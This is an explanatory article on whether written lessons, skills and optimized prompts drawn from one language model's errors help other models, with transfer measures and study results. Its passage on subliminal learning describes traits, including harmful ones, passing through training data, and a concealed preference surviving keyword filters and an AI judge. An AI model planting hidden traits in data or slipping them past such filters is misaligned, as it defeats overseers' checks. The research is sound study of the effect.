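# Do natural-language behavioral lessons learned by one model help a different model?

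## What a behavioral lesson is and how its transfer is measured

A behavioral lesson is written guidance drawn from a language model's behavior, usually its mistakes, and given to a model to improve its performance. It may be a single sentence or a whole folder of files. Because it is ordinary text, any model can read it, but a model other than the one it came from may not benefit. Two models can get different questions wrong, or the same question wrong for different reasons, so advice that corrects one may do nothing for the other or even harm it.

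One such lesson comes from *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2026), in which small language models predicted whether a short Python program would crash. One program compared each element of its input with zero. When the input was text instead of numbers, this comparison raised an error, which a model that answered straight away missed. The lesson reads: "Check each operation for type compatibility before deciding whether execution succeeds."

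We will call the model that made this error model A. A developer can paste the sentence into the instructions of model B, which may already check types but make other mistakes, such as losing count in loops. The question is whether B then improves, stays the same, or starts to report type errors that don't exist.

### How a lesson is made

Faisal and colleagues ran each small model twice on every problem, once answering directly and once reasoning at length in writing first. They kept the problems where reasoning changed the result, for better or worse. For each one, they gave a larger model, GPT-5.4-mini, both answers, the reasoning and the correct solution. It diagnosed what had made the difference and wrote a suggestion. GPT-5.4 then merged the suggestions into three candidate prompts. The researchers picked the best candidate on a separate set of problems and tested it on problems not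 used in any earlier step. The finished prompt is broader than the sentence about types, and requires the model to trace the program on its actual input and report the earliest failure.

Most methods run the model, find its failures, diagnose them, write general advice and test it. The hard part is making the advice general. Faisal and colleagues describe a 918-token prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one) from GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer. The prompt contained worked solutions to three old problems and a rule about problems with "at most *K* special actions". When a new problem allowed at most one typing slip, the model applied the old method and counted five possibilities instead of four. This was one run of one problem, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. To guard against them, the prompt in *Artifact Distillation* (2026) calls for "DOMAIN-GENERAL" lessons, free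 of the names, values and solution steps of the problem at hand.

Lessons come in several forms. A *critique* comments on one particular answer. A *memory entry* is a note that an agent (a model that acts over many steps) stores after one task and retrieves for a later one. A *skill* is a reusable folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. A *constitution*, or specification, is a written set of principles for how a model should behave. Lessons can also be lists of rules, which can be quite formal. *Robust Failure, Conservative Repair* (Ren, Liu and Tan, 2026) gives every rule four fields: the rule, when to use it, when not to use it, and a final check.

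In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent writes a short reflection after a failed attempt and keeps it in memory for the next try at the same task. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared failed with successful runs and had GPT-4 maintain a list of general insights by adding, editing and voting on them. They tested whether the insights carried over to new tasks but did not test them on other models.

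### Source, author and target

A lesson can involve up to three models. It draws on the behavior or errors of the *source model*, the *author model* writes it, and the *target model* receives it. In the experiment of Faisal and colleagues, small Qwen and Gemma models were the sources and targets, and the two GPT models wrote all the lessons. In *Artifact Distillation*, a large model reviews its own wrong answer and writes a lesson for a smaller model, so the source and author are the same model.

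Many studies change two of these roles at once, so it is unclear which change produced the gain. A strong model's lesson may help a weak model because the strong model knows more, regardless of which errors prompted the lesson. Faisal and colleagues tested this by keeping the small models' recorded failures fixed and replacing the GPT models that wrote the lessons with small local models. Accuracy fell by 4.5 to 6.6 points on predicting crashes and by 3.8 to 11.4 points on working out which input would produce a given program output. The GPT-written lessons had raised accuracy on those tasks by only 6.0 and 3.5 points respectively, so the switch to weaker writers removed most or all of the benefit.

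### Reading a lesson and training on it

Developers can put a lesson's text in the target model's prompt, which leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. Or they can train the target on data made with the lesson, after which it no longer needs to see the text. Developers often use this second method for constitutions.

In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) gave code models of at most 1.5 billion parameters information about their own errors, both in prompts and through training. On 40 programming tasks that the models had found difficult, prompts with the error information led to a program that passed the public tests on 10 tasks, while prompts of the same form without the content did so on 12. A model with a small add-on to its weights, trained on the errors, succeeded on 8 tasks. The unmodified model also succeeded on 8, and a model with an add-on trained on deliberately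 mismatched errors succeeded on 10. These results show that a lesson can fail to help even the model it came from, but the counts are small and İşcan did not test for equivalence, so they do not show that error content is worthless.

Training can also give a model a trait from another model's output when the text contains no lesson at all, an effect called *subliminal learning*. Alex Cloud and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in Nature in April 2026. According to a press release, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they prompted a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to favor something such as owls or a certain tree, had it produce only numbers, and trained a student model on them. The student then mentioned the teacher's favorite over 60% of the time, against 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. Harmful behavior transferred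 in the same way. But the effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers needs a shared base model, the pretrained network both start from.

*Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a forum post responding to the results Cloud and colleagues first released in 2025, reports a way around that limit. The experimenters had Gemma 3 12B answer everyday prompts with a concealed fondness for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They deleted every answer in which keyword filters or an AI judge detected the subject, then trained other models on the rest. Qwen3 14B and OLMo2 13B, which come from different model families, picked up the fondness, while training on clean data had no such effect. Sometimes the fondness shifted to a similar subject, such as Lenin instead of Stalin. The filtered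 answers still contained faint traces of meaning. For example, when asked for a color that describes joy, the pro-Catholic Gemma answered "Gold", and its metaphor for homework was "A thorny crown". The experimenters say the method is not strictly subliminal, and one commenter preferred to call it "subtle generalization".

Newer work qualifies the original finding but does not overturn it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small students on number sequences from teachers that shared varying amounts of their training history. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the median rise among those was 35.3 percentage points. When their architectures differed, the share was 14% and the median rise was 2.5 points. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026),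 in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found weak transfer between different base models. Abilities may follow the same pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student became better at counting letters after training on a more capable Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, but reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

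*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The teacher's prompt pushes its internal activity in a certain direction, and training on its output reproduces that push in the student. Part of the direction is specific to the teacher's model, so training on the same numbers has less effect on a different model. A natural-language lesson does not depend on the two models being alike internally, because its content is in the words. It can still fail if the words do not suit the target's *failure profile*, meaning which cases the target gets wrong and how.

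### The measures

In an invented example, model B solves 60 of 100 cases without a lesson, 70 with a lesson drawn from its own errors, and 64 with model A's lesson. The *own-lesson gain* is 10 and the *transfer gain* is 4. If B solved only 57 with A's lesson, the transfer gain would be −3, which is *negative transfer*.

The 4 is a net figure, and it may conceal a good deal of movement:

| | Right with A's lesson | Wrong with A's lesson |
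|---|---|---|
| B right alone (60) | 55 | 5 |
| B wrong alone (40) | 9 | 31 |

Nine cases went from wrong to right (*fixes*), and five went from right to wrong (*degradations*). A lesson with four fixes and no degradations would have the same transfer gain, but most users would prefer it because it wouldn't break anything that used to work.

Real counts can be worse than the invented ones. Ren and colleagues ran two prompt optimizers on 400 reasoning problems, starting from the same cheat sheet. ProTeGi fixed 32 answers and broke 24, for a net gain of 2 percentage points. GEPA fixed 16 and broke 28, for a net loss of 3 points. Both optimizers revised the prompt for the model they were tested on, so lessons can break correct answers even on the model they were written for.

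Two more measures depend on which cases each model fails. Suppose A also fails on 24 of B's 40 failures. Those 24 are *shared failures*, and the other 16, which A gets right, are *target-only failures*. Suppose also that the rule in A's lesson activates on 30 of the 100 cases, and that B would have got 12 of those wrong without the rule. The rule's *activation precision* for B is then 12 out of 30, or 40%. B would have got the other 18 right without the rule, so the rule can only do harm there, and even a sound rule can lower B's score.

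Faisal, Ren, İşcan and their colleagues all measure task accuracy by counting correct answers or working programs, so their results should not be read as evidence about honesty or sycophancy. The same calculation would work for conduct if each case were, for example, a conversation in which the model either flatters the user or does not.

### What a fair test needs

B should face the same cases with and without the lesson. This pairing reveals fixes and degradations and allows a test such as McNemar's, which ignores the unchanged cases and calculates how often a fair coin would split the changed ones at least as unevenly. For 9 fixes and 5 degradations, that would happen about 42% of the time, so the invented transfer gain of 4 could easily be luck. With ten times as many cases and the same proportions, 90 fixes and 50 degradations, it would happen about one time in a thousand. Many degradations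 also make a net gain harder to trust. ProTeGi gained 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to +5.5. Ren and colleagues' proposed method gained 2.75 points from 11 fixes and no degradations, with an interval from 1.25 to 4.5.

That second result has a different weakness, which the paper acknowledges. The researchers had narrowed the conditions for using a rule after seeing which of the 400 test problems it fixed or broke, so those problems no longer counted as held-out data. On 295 fresh problems the gain shrank to 1.36 points, or four fixes and no degradations. The gain was still positive, but four changed answers are too few to rule out chance (exact McNemar test, p = 0.125).

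The comparison should also include the target's own lesson. If B gains 4 points from A's lesson and 10 from its own, some of the benefit was lost in transfer. If B gains nothing from either, B may make poor use of written advice, or the task may leave no room for advice to help. Faisal and colleagues report an average gain across their four tasks of 3.5 points with a model's own prompt and 1.3 with another model's. The GPT authors were the same in both conditions, so the gap reflects the change of source.

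The own-lesson gain is a reference point, though, and a model can gain more from another model's lessons. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on five of six measures with a skill library from the weaker Claude Sonnet than with its own. The paper's explanation is that Opus made too few basic mistakes to write down the basic rules. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Mistral Large had a success rate of 0.289 with rules collected by Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.170 with its own. In both cases the other model supplied the experience, including the errors, and also wrote the lessons, so the advantage may come from either.

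Any added text can change a model's answers, so tests need a control text of similar length. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) argues that a length-matched placebo should be standard in tests of prompt skills. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, illustrates the need for one. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four data-science skills based on research on the subject, not on any model's failures, and nine model configurations used them on 56 tasks. The configurations passed 67.5% of the time with the skills, 66.9% with equally long instructions about setting up office supplies, and 68.3% with no skill. Compared with no skill, the generated skills helped in 19 task-model pairings and hurt in 23.

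The office-supplies control rules out length as the cause of a gain, but it does not show whether a lesson beats generic advice such as "work step by step and check edge cases". Testing that requires a generic instruction as the control. This matters for Faisal and colleagues' result because their finished prompts are fairly generic themselves, with 56% including an instruction to track the program's state and 31% including one to check edge cases. They found that prompts written without access to the reasoning traces scored 2.9 points lower on average, which suggests that the diagnosis contributes something. But they did not compare their prompts with generic advice of the same length, so part of the 1.3-point transfer gain could have come from any sensible reminder.

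## When a rule drawn from one model's errors should help another

The type-checking rule from the previous section may help a model that misses type errors but harm one that already catches them. In *Robust Failure, Conservative Repair*, Ren and colleagues expressed this trade-off as an inequality and built a repair method around it. Their experiments, like all the others in this section, measure task accuracy, not conduct.

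### The activation-precision threshold

In their theory, a rule comes with a trigger, which says where the rule applies, and a boundary, which lists exceptions. A case is *active* if it meets the trigger and none of the exceptions. The theory also assumes a fixed starting prompt, because what a model gets wrong depends on the instructions it already has. Three numbers then describe what a rule does to a given model:

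- *p*, the activation precision, is the share of active cases that the model gets wrong without the rule.
- *f*, the fix rate, is the share of those wrong answers that the rule corrects.
- *r*, the degradation rate, is the share of the model's right answers on active cases that the rule turns wrong.

Pick an active case at random. With probability *p* the model would have failed, and the rule repairs such a failure with probability *f*. With probability 1 − *p* the model would have been right, and the rule spoils such an answer with probability *r*. The expected change in accuracy per active case is therefore

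*p*·*f* − (1 − *p*)·*r*

which is above zero exactly when

*p* > *r* / (*f* + *r*)

Multiplying the change by the share of cases that are active gives the effect on the overall score.

Suppose that *f* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. A source model that fails on half of the active cases gains a net 25 right answers per hundred active cases (0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25). A target model that fails on a tenth of them loses a net 3 per hundred (0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.03). The rule repairs and damages answers at the same rates in both models, but the target has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to damage.

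Medicine uses the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold probability of disease as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting *f* for *B* and *r* for *H* gives *r*/(*f* + *r*). A treatment with almost no side effects is worth giving even when the disease is unlikely. Likewise, a rule that never breaks a right answer has a threshold of zero, so it helps any model with at least one error that the rule can fix.

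### Why a gain on the source proves nothing about the target

Ren and colleagues prove that for any *f* and *r* above zero there can be a source that the rule helps and a target that it hurts. The proof generalizes the worked example, with one model's *p* above the threshold and the other's below. It doesn't establish how often this happens, but there is a reason to expect it. Whoever writes a rule writes it to cover cases that the source got wrong, which raises *p* for the source and does nothing comparable for the target. A developer who tests the rule only on the source is therefore testing it on the model it is most likely to help.

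Changing the starting prompt can reverse a rule's effect on a single model. Suppose the rule is active on 50 cases, and the model fails 25 of them with a plain prompt. With the same *f* and *r* as before, the rule adds about 12 right answers. The developer then writes a better prompt that fixes 22 of the 25 failures without the rule. Only 3 of the 50 cases are still wrong, so *p* drops to 0.06, and the same rule now reduces the number of right answers by about 3.

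In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the gain shrank in this way but did not reverse. Their starting prompt was a cheat sheet, a format that Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) introduced in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*. A model condenses a large set of worked examples into a short page of advice. On 400 problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, GPT-4.1-mini scored 56.00% with a plain prompt, 68.50% with the cheat sheet, 69.50% with the rules alone and 71.25% with both. The rules therefore added 13.5 points to the plain prompt's score and 2.75 to the cheat sheet's. The comparison is rough, because the rules were active on 132 problems with the plain prompt and only 39 times with the cheat sheet.

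A developer might be able to predict the target's *p* by comparing which cases the two models fail. Ren and colleagues define failure overlap as the share of the source's failures that the target also gets wrong. If a rule were active on exactly the source's failures, the target's *p* would equal this overlap. A target that shares 4 of the source's 40 failures would then have a *p* of 0.1, below the threshold in the example, so a low overlap is a reason for caution. A high overlap is weaker evidence that the rule will help, because the two models may get the same case wrong for different reasons, and then the rule won't fix it for both.

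Even the warning depends on the rule being active only where the source model fails, and real rules are also active elsewhere. For the four rules in the study's final set, the source's activation precision ranged from 12.5% to 91.7%. Such rules may also reach failures that only the target model makes, which the overlap figure ignores. These failures can matter a good deal, because Faisal and colleagues found that prompts moved between models fixed target-only failures more than twice as often as shared ones.

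### Rules refined on one model's errors

Before building their method, Ren and colleagues tried the obvious approach of refining a prompt on the errors of one model. Their program wrote a cheat sheet from 75 examples and revised it up to four times against the source's mistakes. It then added short "case studies" for groups of mistakes that remained. It checked every change on the source alone. On five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the finished prompt did worse than an ordinary cheat sheet on all four of the other models they tried:

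| Target model | Cheat sheet | Prompt refined on the source's errors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.1% | 83.7% | −3.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.4% | 80.4% | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.3% | 75.7% | −2.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.7% | 84.0% | −3.7 |

Being closely related to the source model may not help much. The main study used GPT-4.1-mini as the source, and GPT-4.1, a larger model from the same family, lost more than Gemini or Llama did.

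Ren and colleagues conclude that the rules had become patches for one model's peculiarities. That is plausible, but their inequality suggests that some of the losses may come from poor rules rather than from good rules in the wrong model. The program accepted a revision if it fixed at least 20% of a sample of failures and broke no more than 20% of a sample of right answers. At those limits, *f* and *r* are both 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5. A model that gets 80 of 100 cases right would gain 4 answers from such a revision and lose 16. The program could therefore accept changes that hurt the source model too. The table doesn't include the source's score, which would show whether this happened.

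### Building rules from shared failures

The method that Ren and colleagues propose, RFCR, tries to keep *p* high for models it has never seen. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, act as proxies for possible targets. The procedure has five steps:

1. The source (GPT-4.1-mini) and both proxies answer the training problems with the cheat sheet in their prompts.
2. The program sorts the problems. It keeps those that the source and at least one proxy get wrong (shared failures), those that only the source gets wrong, and those that every model gets right.
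3. The source model writes candidate rules for clusters of similar shared failures. It also sees problems that only it got wrong, as examples of where the rule must not apply, and these shape the rule's "do not use when" field.
4. Each candidate goes through an acceptance test on the 40% of the training problems that played no part in writing it.
5. The program narrows the triggers of accepted rules that fire too often. If no rule passes the test, the cheat sheet stays as it was.

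Software searches each new question for the rule's keywords. If it finds a match, the model receives the cheat sheet and the rule. Otherwise, the software returns the answer the model gave with the cheat sheet alone, so the rule cannot change answers to questions that don't match.

The acceptance test is deliberately conservative. It takes the low end of a 95% confidence interval for the fix rate on the proxy that benefits least. It then subtracts a length penalty and the high end of the interval for the degradation rate on the proxy that degrades most. A rule that fixes all 10 of 10 shared failures is scored as if its fix rate were only 72%, and one that breaks none of 20 easy problems is scored as if its degradation rate were 16%. In the main experiment, a rule also had to break no correct answers during the test. Only three of 18 tasks ended up with a rule.

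The second step leaves out problems that the source gets right and a proxy gets wrong, because fixing them cannot raise the source's score. But a model whose failures differ from the source's would benefit most from help with those problems. RFCR repairs mistakes that models have in common and cannot find mistakes that only the target makes.

Other systems also reject rules that do too much harm. *GRASP* (2026) limits how many correct answers a new skill may turn wrong, and tries to narrow the skill's trigger if it turns any wrong. In *SAGE* (2026), a statistical gate produced the highest final score in all 20 settings and, in 19 of them, a lower rate of degradations than keeping every edit that raised the average score. But *TAME* (2026) cites an analysis by Hu and Tang in which the statistical gates they tested ended no higher than the simple policy of keeping whatever scored better. Even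 a strict gate does not measure *p* for any other model if it tests only the model being improved. RFCR uses proxies to try to fill that gap.

### How well the repair worked on the source

RFCR fixed 11 of the 400 problems, seven in a task about geometric shapes and four in a task about what a pronoun refers to. A single geometry rule produced six of these fixes. The rule for spotting logical fallacies was active four times and changed nothing, and no rule for counting objects passed the acceptance test.

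Accuracy on the 295 held-out problems rose from 66.10% to 67.46%, and a rule was active on only 16 of them. The published confidence interval for this gain, 0.34 to 2.71 points, excludes zero, although the exact test in the previous section could not rule out chance. The interval excludes zero because it comes from repeatedly resampling the same 295 results, in which no problem got worse, so no resample can show a loss. Its lower end, 0.34 points, is equivalent to correcting one problem out of 295.

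Ren and colleagues narrowed one trigger on test problems, which makes the 400-problem result a development figure, but the narrowing accounts for little of the gain. Before it, the rules already had nine fixes and no net loss on any task, for a gain of 2.25 points. The changed trigger belongs to the pronoun rule and now looks for "needed one" or "told that". Those phrases are specific to this set of questions, and the paper presents the change as an example, not a general technique. After the change, the rule's activations fell from 35 to 15 and its fixes rose from one to four. Narrowing a trigger can't create fixes by itself, so either the new keywords caught questions that the old ones had missed, or the model answered some of the same questions differently the second time.

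None of this tests the inequality, because *r* was zero on the source and so the threshold was zero too. The rule with the lowest activation precision, 12.5%, still gained an answer, while the fallacy rule gained none at 50%. A more informative experiment left out the cheat sheet and varied who decided when to apply the rules:

| Condition (no cheat sheet) | Fixes | Degradations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
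| No rules | – | – | 56.00% |
| All rules shown on every question | 78 | 38 | 66.00% |
| Keyword match decides whether the rules count | 43 | 3 | 66.00% |
| Keyword match with boundaries | 54 | 0 | 69.50% |

Showing the rules everywhere and restricting them by keyword gave the same accuracy, but showing them everywhere broke 38 right answers, while restricting them broke only three. That difference could determine whether the rules help a different model. When the rules are shown everywhere, every question counts as active, so *p* is GPT-4.1-mini's error rate, 0.44. The counts give an *f* of 0.44 and an *r* of 0.17, which put the threshold at 0.28. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate is well above that, so the rules help it. A stronger model that failed on only 20% of the questions, with the same *f* and *r*, would lose 4.7 points.

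The comparison with the prompt optimizers ProTeGi and GEPA is weaker evidence than it appears. On three of the four tasks, GEPA returned the original cheat sheet unchanged. Those tasks still produced 5 of its 16 fixes and 16 of its 28 degradations, because the model's new answers to the same prompt differed from the stored ones. Variation between runs therefore accounts for 11 of GEPA's net loss of 12 answers. Its one rewritten prompt produced 11 fixes and 12 degradations. RFCR avoids this variation wherever no rule is active, because it copies the stored answer. RFCR was also a much larger effort, using 35,000 to 45,000 model calls in total, while GEPA had a budget of 680 evaluations per task. RFCR's gain still looks real on these problems, because chance, at the rate seen with GEPA's unchanged prompts, would account for only about one of RFCR's 11 fixes.

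### What happened on other models

Ren and colleagues then gave the finished rules to four other models. They did not use keyword matching here. Every model saw all the rules on all 400 questions and had to judge for itself when to apply them. All questions again count as active, so the published totals are enough to work out *p*, *f*, *r* and the threshold for each model:

| Target model | *p* | *f* | *r* | Threshold | Fixes / degradations | Change |
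|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 | 16 / 0 | +4.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.49 | 0.066 | 0.010 | 0.13 | 13 / 2 | +2.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.07 | 4 / 1 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.48 | 3 / 5 | −0.50 |

Mistral and Qwen gained most, which Ren and colleagues take as a sign that the rules contain task knowledge that weaker models lack. But both models were proxies, meaning that the method built the rules from failures they shared with the source model and accepted only rules that helped them, so their gains don't test transfer to a new model. When Ren and colleagues left each model family out of the acceptance step in turn, its gain barely changed (14 answers instead of 16 for Mistral, 11 either way for Qwen), but they did not write new rules without that family. Claude Haiku and Gemini are the only new models,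 and the confidence interval for each one's gain includes zero. Huang tested skills that did not come from model failures and found no reliable difference in benefit between weaker and stronger models.

The results for Gemini and Haiku also show that the effect of a rule depends on more than *p*. Gemini made more errors than Haiku and so had more to gain, yet its accuracy fell, because it fixed a smaller share of its errors and spoiled a larger share of its right answers. Eight changed answers are too few to support a conclusion, but *RCCM* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger reversal of the same kind, from replacing a request for full reasoning with a request for terse drafts. On the same 120 math questions, the change fixed 20 answers and broke 5 for Phi-4 Mini Reasoning, and fixed 5 and broke 37 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The models had started with similar numbers of errors, 37 for Phi (*p*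 = 0.31) and 32 for Qwen (*p* = 0.27). The fix rates were 0.54 for Phi and 0.16 for Qwen, and the degradation rates were 0.06 and 0.42. The instruction did not come from any model's errors, and Phi had a higher limit on the length of its answers. Still, nobody could have predicted the reversal from *p*. The proof by Ren and colleagues gives source and target the same *f* and *r*, so it isolates the effect of differences in *p* and leaves out differences in *f* and *r*, which may be just as important.

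One reason for different fix rates is that some models can't carry out the advice. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026), 86% of the weak-model runs that failed despite having a skill violated a requirement stated in the skill. How a rule is added to the prompt also matters, and the same change can help one model and hurt another. In an exploratory test, Ren and colleagues merged a repair into the text of the cheat sheet instead of adding it as a separate rule. On object counting, this raised Qwen's score by 24.0 points and Mistral's by 11.7, but lowered GPT-4.1's by 15.7.

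A rule that the target seldom needs can also help if its degradation rate is low. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop*, Claude Opus did better with Sonnet's library than with its own. This may be because Sonnet's rules almost never made Opus's work worse, so a few fixes were enough to produce a gain.

It is unclear how often a rule really helps one model and hurts another. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) measured 117 pairings of a web-development skill with a project on four models and found that 74% helped at least one model and hurt at least one other. Skill effects on one model had almost no correlation with effects on another. Chance alone could produce this pattern, though. If each effect were independently as likely to be positive as negative, the four models would show a mix of the two 87.5% of the time. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (2026) compared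 skills for reading screenshots on a Sonnet and an Opus model and detected none that helped one model and hurt the other. But some effects differed by several points between the models, and the study could not establish for any skill that the two effects were within 5 points of each other.

### Effects outside the active cases

The inequality assumes that a rule changes nothing where it isn't active. RFCR ensures this by withholding an inactive rule and returning the stored answer. Most agents, however, keep at least a short description of every skill in the prompt, even when the skill isn't active.

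In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) compared agents on office tasks with and without libraries of skills, which were drawn from an analysis of each agent's own failures. Across 18 comparisons they counted 553 fixes and 324 degradations, and in some of the degradations the agent had never opened a skill. For example, one question asked for a moving average of a customs-duty rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 37.708% without skills, but answered 38.757% with each of three libraries, though it opened none of their skills. Two of the skill descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs". Tank and Nama attribute 14 of the 81 degradations on financial questions to this kind of influence from unopened skills. They ran each condition once, so some of the changes are probably due to chance. The influence was often beneficial, too. On spreadsheet tasks, two of the three agents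 made most of their gains without opening a skill.

Not every study finds such spillover. In *One Skill Takes Over* (2026), adding a skill for an unrelated job did not change performance, but adding a second skill for the same job hurt every model. Two rules that apply to the same case can therefore interfere with each other, which a calculation that considers one rule at a time cannot account for.

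In *Not All Skills Help*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided the assumption by measuring what each rule did on each kind of task. They hid random subsets of an agent's rules in 12 trials on each of 15 tasks, and compared the agent's success with and without each rule. A rule about matching names to contacts before requesting money raised the success rate by 0.50 on a shared-expenses task and lowered it by 0.67 on a task that involved a single app. Its average effect was close to zero, so a test of the overall score would have missed both effects. These estimates are noisy, with only about five trials per rule and task, but they were still useful. On the harder half of a benchmark of everyday app tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 52.5% without the rules and 49.9% with all of them. It scored 66.4% after the researchers reorganized the library, added a few handwritten templates, and hid the rules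 that their measurements predicted would hurt each task. Hiding the rules with the best predicted effects instead lowered performance, so the gain did not come merely from a shorter prompt. They repeated the measurement for each of seven models, using 180 runs per model, because they argued that a rule's effect depends on the model using it.

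## Experiments that move an optimized prompt to another model

Developers often use automatic prompt optimizers to write lessons. An optimizer, such as ProTeGi or GEPA from the previous section, tests a prompt on a model and rewrites it based on the model's errors. The finished prompt usually contains lessons, sometimes mixed with formatting rules and worked examples. Researchers can paste it unchanged into another model's instructions and compare scores. All the transfer results in this section measure task accuracy, not conduct.

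### How an optimizer writes a prompt

Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, describe a loop that most optimizers share in some form:

1. Start with a prompt. A person can write it, or a model can guess it from sample questions and answers.
2. Have the model being tuned answer a set of questions with this prompt, and score the answers.
3. Show a second model the prompt and a few of the wrong answers. The second model considers what the prompt lacks and writes a revision.
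4. Score the revisions, keep the best prompts found so far, and repeat.

Here, the model being tuned is called the source and the second model is called the author. In each of three rounds, Ye and colleagues' program, PE2, kept the four best prompts and wrote four revisions of each. It could return to an earlier prompt, because a revision often scores worse than the prompt it revises. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) adds a common safeguard to the same loop. It uses half of the examples to find errors, the other half to choose the best revision, and a separate test set to calculate the final score.

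Some revisions simply correct a mistake. In a task that asked for rhymes, PE2's first prompt told the model to swap the first letter of each word, and 35% of the answers were right. The next version corrected the instruction to "Generate a word that rhymes with the input word", a change that should help any model, and accuracy rose to 45%.

### How a prompt comes to fit one model

The loop keeps any wording that raises the source's score, whatever the reason. Ye and colleagues gave PE2 examples of base-8 addition without telling it the base. PE2 came up with a shortcut: add the numbers as usual, then add 2 if both are below 50, and 22 otherwise. This is right for 5 + 6 (13) and 75 + 7 (104), but wrong for 1 + 2. Even so, the source scored 37% with the shortcut and 28% with an optimized prompt that explained base 8. The shortcut scored higher because the source was bad at base-8 arithmetic.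 A model that could do such sums would score much higher with the explanation, because the shortcut would make it get many of them wrong.

Models can also react differently to the same text for reasons unrelated to any task. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) measured how often six small models got stuck repeating a single token. Each model started from two random tokens and repeatedly predicted the most likely next token from the last two. Putting the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents in front of the input raised the share of stuck runs from 0.21 to 0.98 for Falcon3 1B and lowered it from 0.51 to zero for Qwen1.5 1.8B. The share rose for two models and fell for four, and none of Vera Zúñiga's five proposed explanations held up on a wider set of models and texts. The measure works only when the model sees a few tokens at a time, so it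 provides little evidence about full-length prompts.

A prompt tuned on one model is often not the best prompt for another. Yaxuan Wang, Quan Liu and colleagues (2025), who developed PromptBridge to move prompts between models, call this "model drifting". It means that the transfer gain is smaller than the target model's own-lesson gain. It does not imply negative transfer, because the prompt can still be better than no lesson.

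### Early tests

Ye and colleagues took four optimized prompts for grade-school math problems, two tuned on text-davinci-003 and two on PaLM 2-L, and ran them on four other models. They compared each prompt with the well-known instruction "Let's think step by step." The optimized prompts generally did better on Mistral 7B and Yi 6B, but all four did worse on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. They found no consistent pattern and concluded that optimizers tend to find model-specific prompts. They suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had seen the step-by-step phrase often in training, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data.

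These prompts contained very little that a model could learn from. One was "Let's solve the problem step-by-step and calculate the required total value correctly." The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a lucky wording transfers, and is weaker evidence about lessons drawn from errors.

Two studies had better results, each with a single source model. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts for five reasoning tasks on DeepSeek-V3 and ran them on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The tuned prompts usually beat the starting prompts, but by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse. In *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025), prompts tuned on GPT-3.5-turbo improved GPT-4o's results by 1.3% to 3.3% over default prompts, averaged over five runs. Further tuning on GPT-4o with a standard optimizer often reduced these gains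 because early corrections overwrote useful instructions.

### Gains on chess puzzles and questions about images

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tuned prompts for eight models, using 559 chess puzzles for tuning and 559 for testing. Each model received a position and a list of the legal moves and had to name the best move. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model got every move of the solution right. With the shared starting prompt, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move", the models solved between 6% and 32% of the test puzzles. When an optimizer needed a model to write prompts, it used Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solves 55%.

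The study used six optimizers. GEPA and SIMBA use written feedback on errors, while the other four use only the score. Several optimizers add solved puzzles to the prompt, either instead of advice or alongside it. Tuning clearly helped four of the eight models, and the largest average gain was 7.57 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

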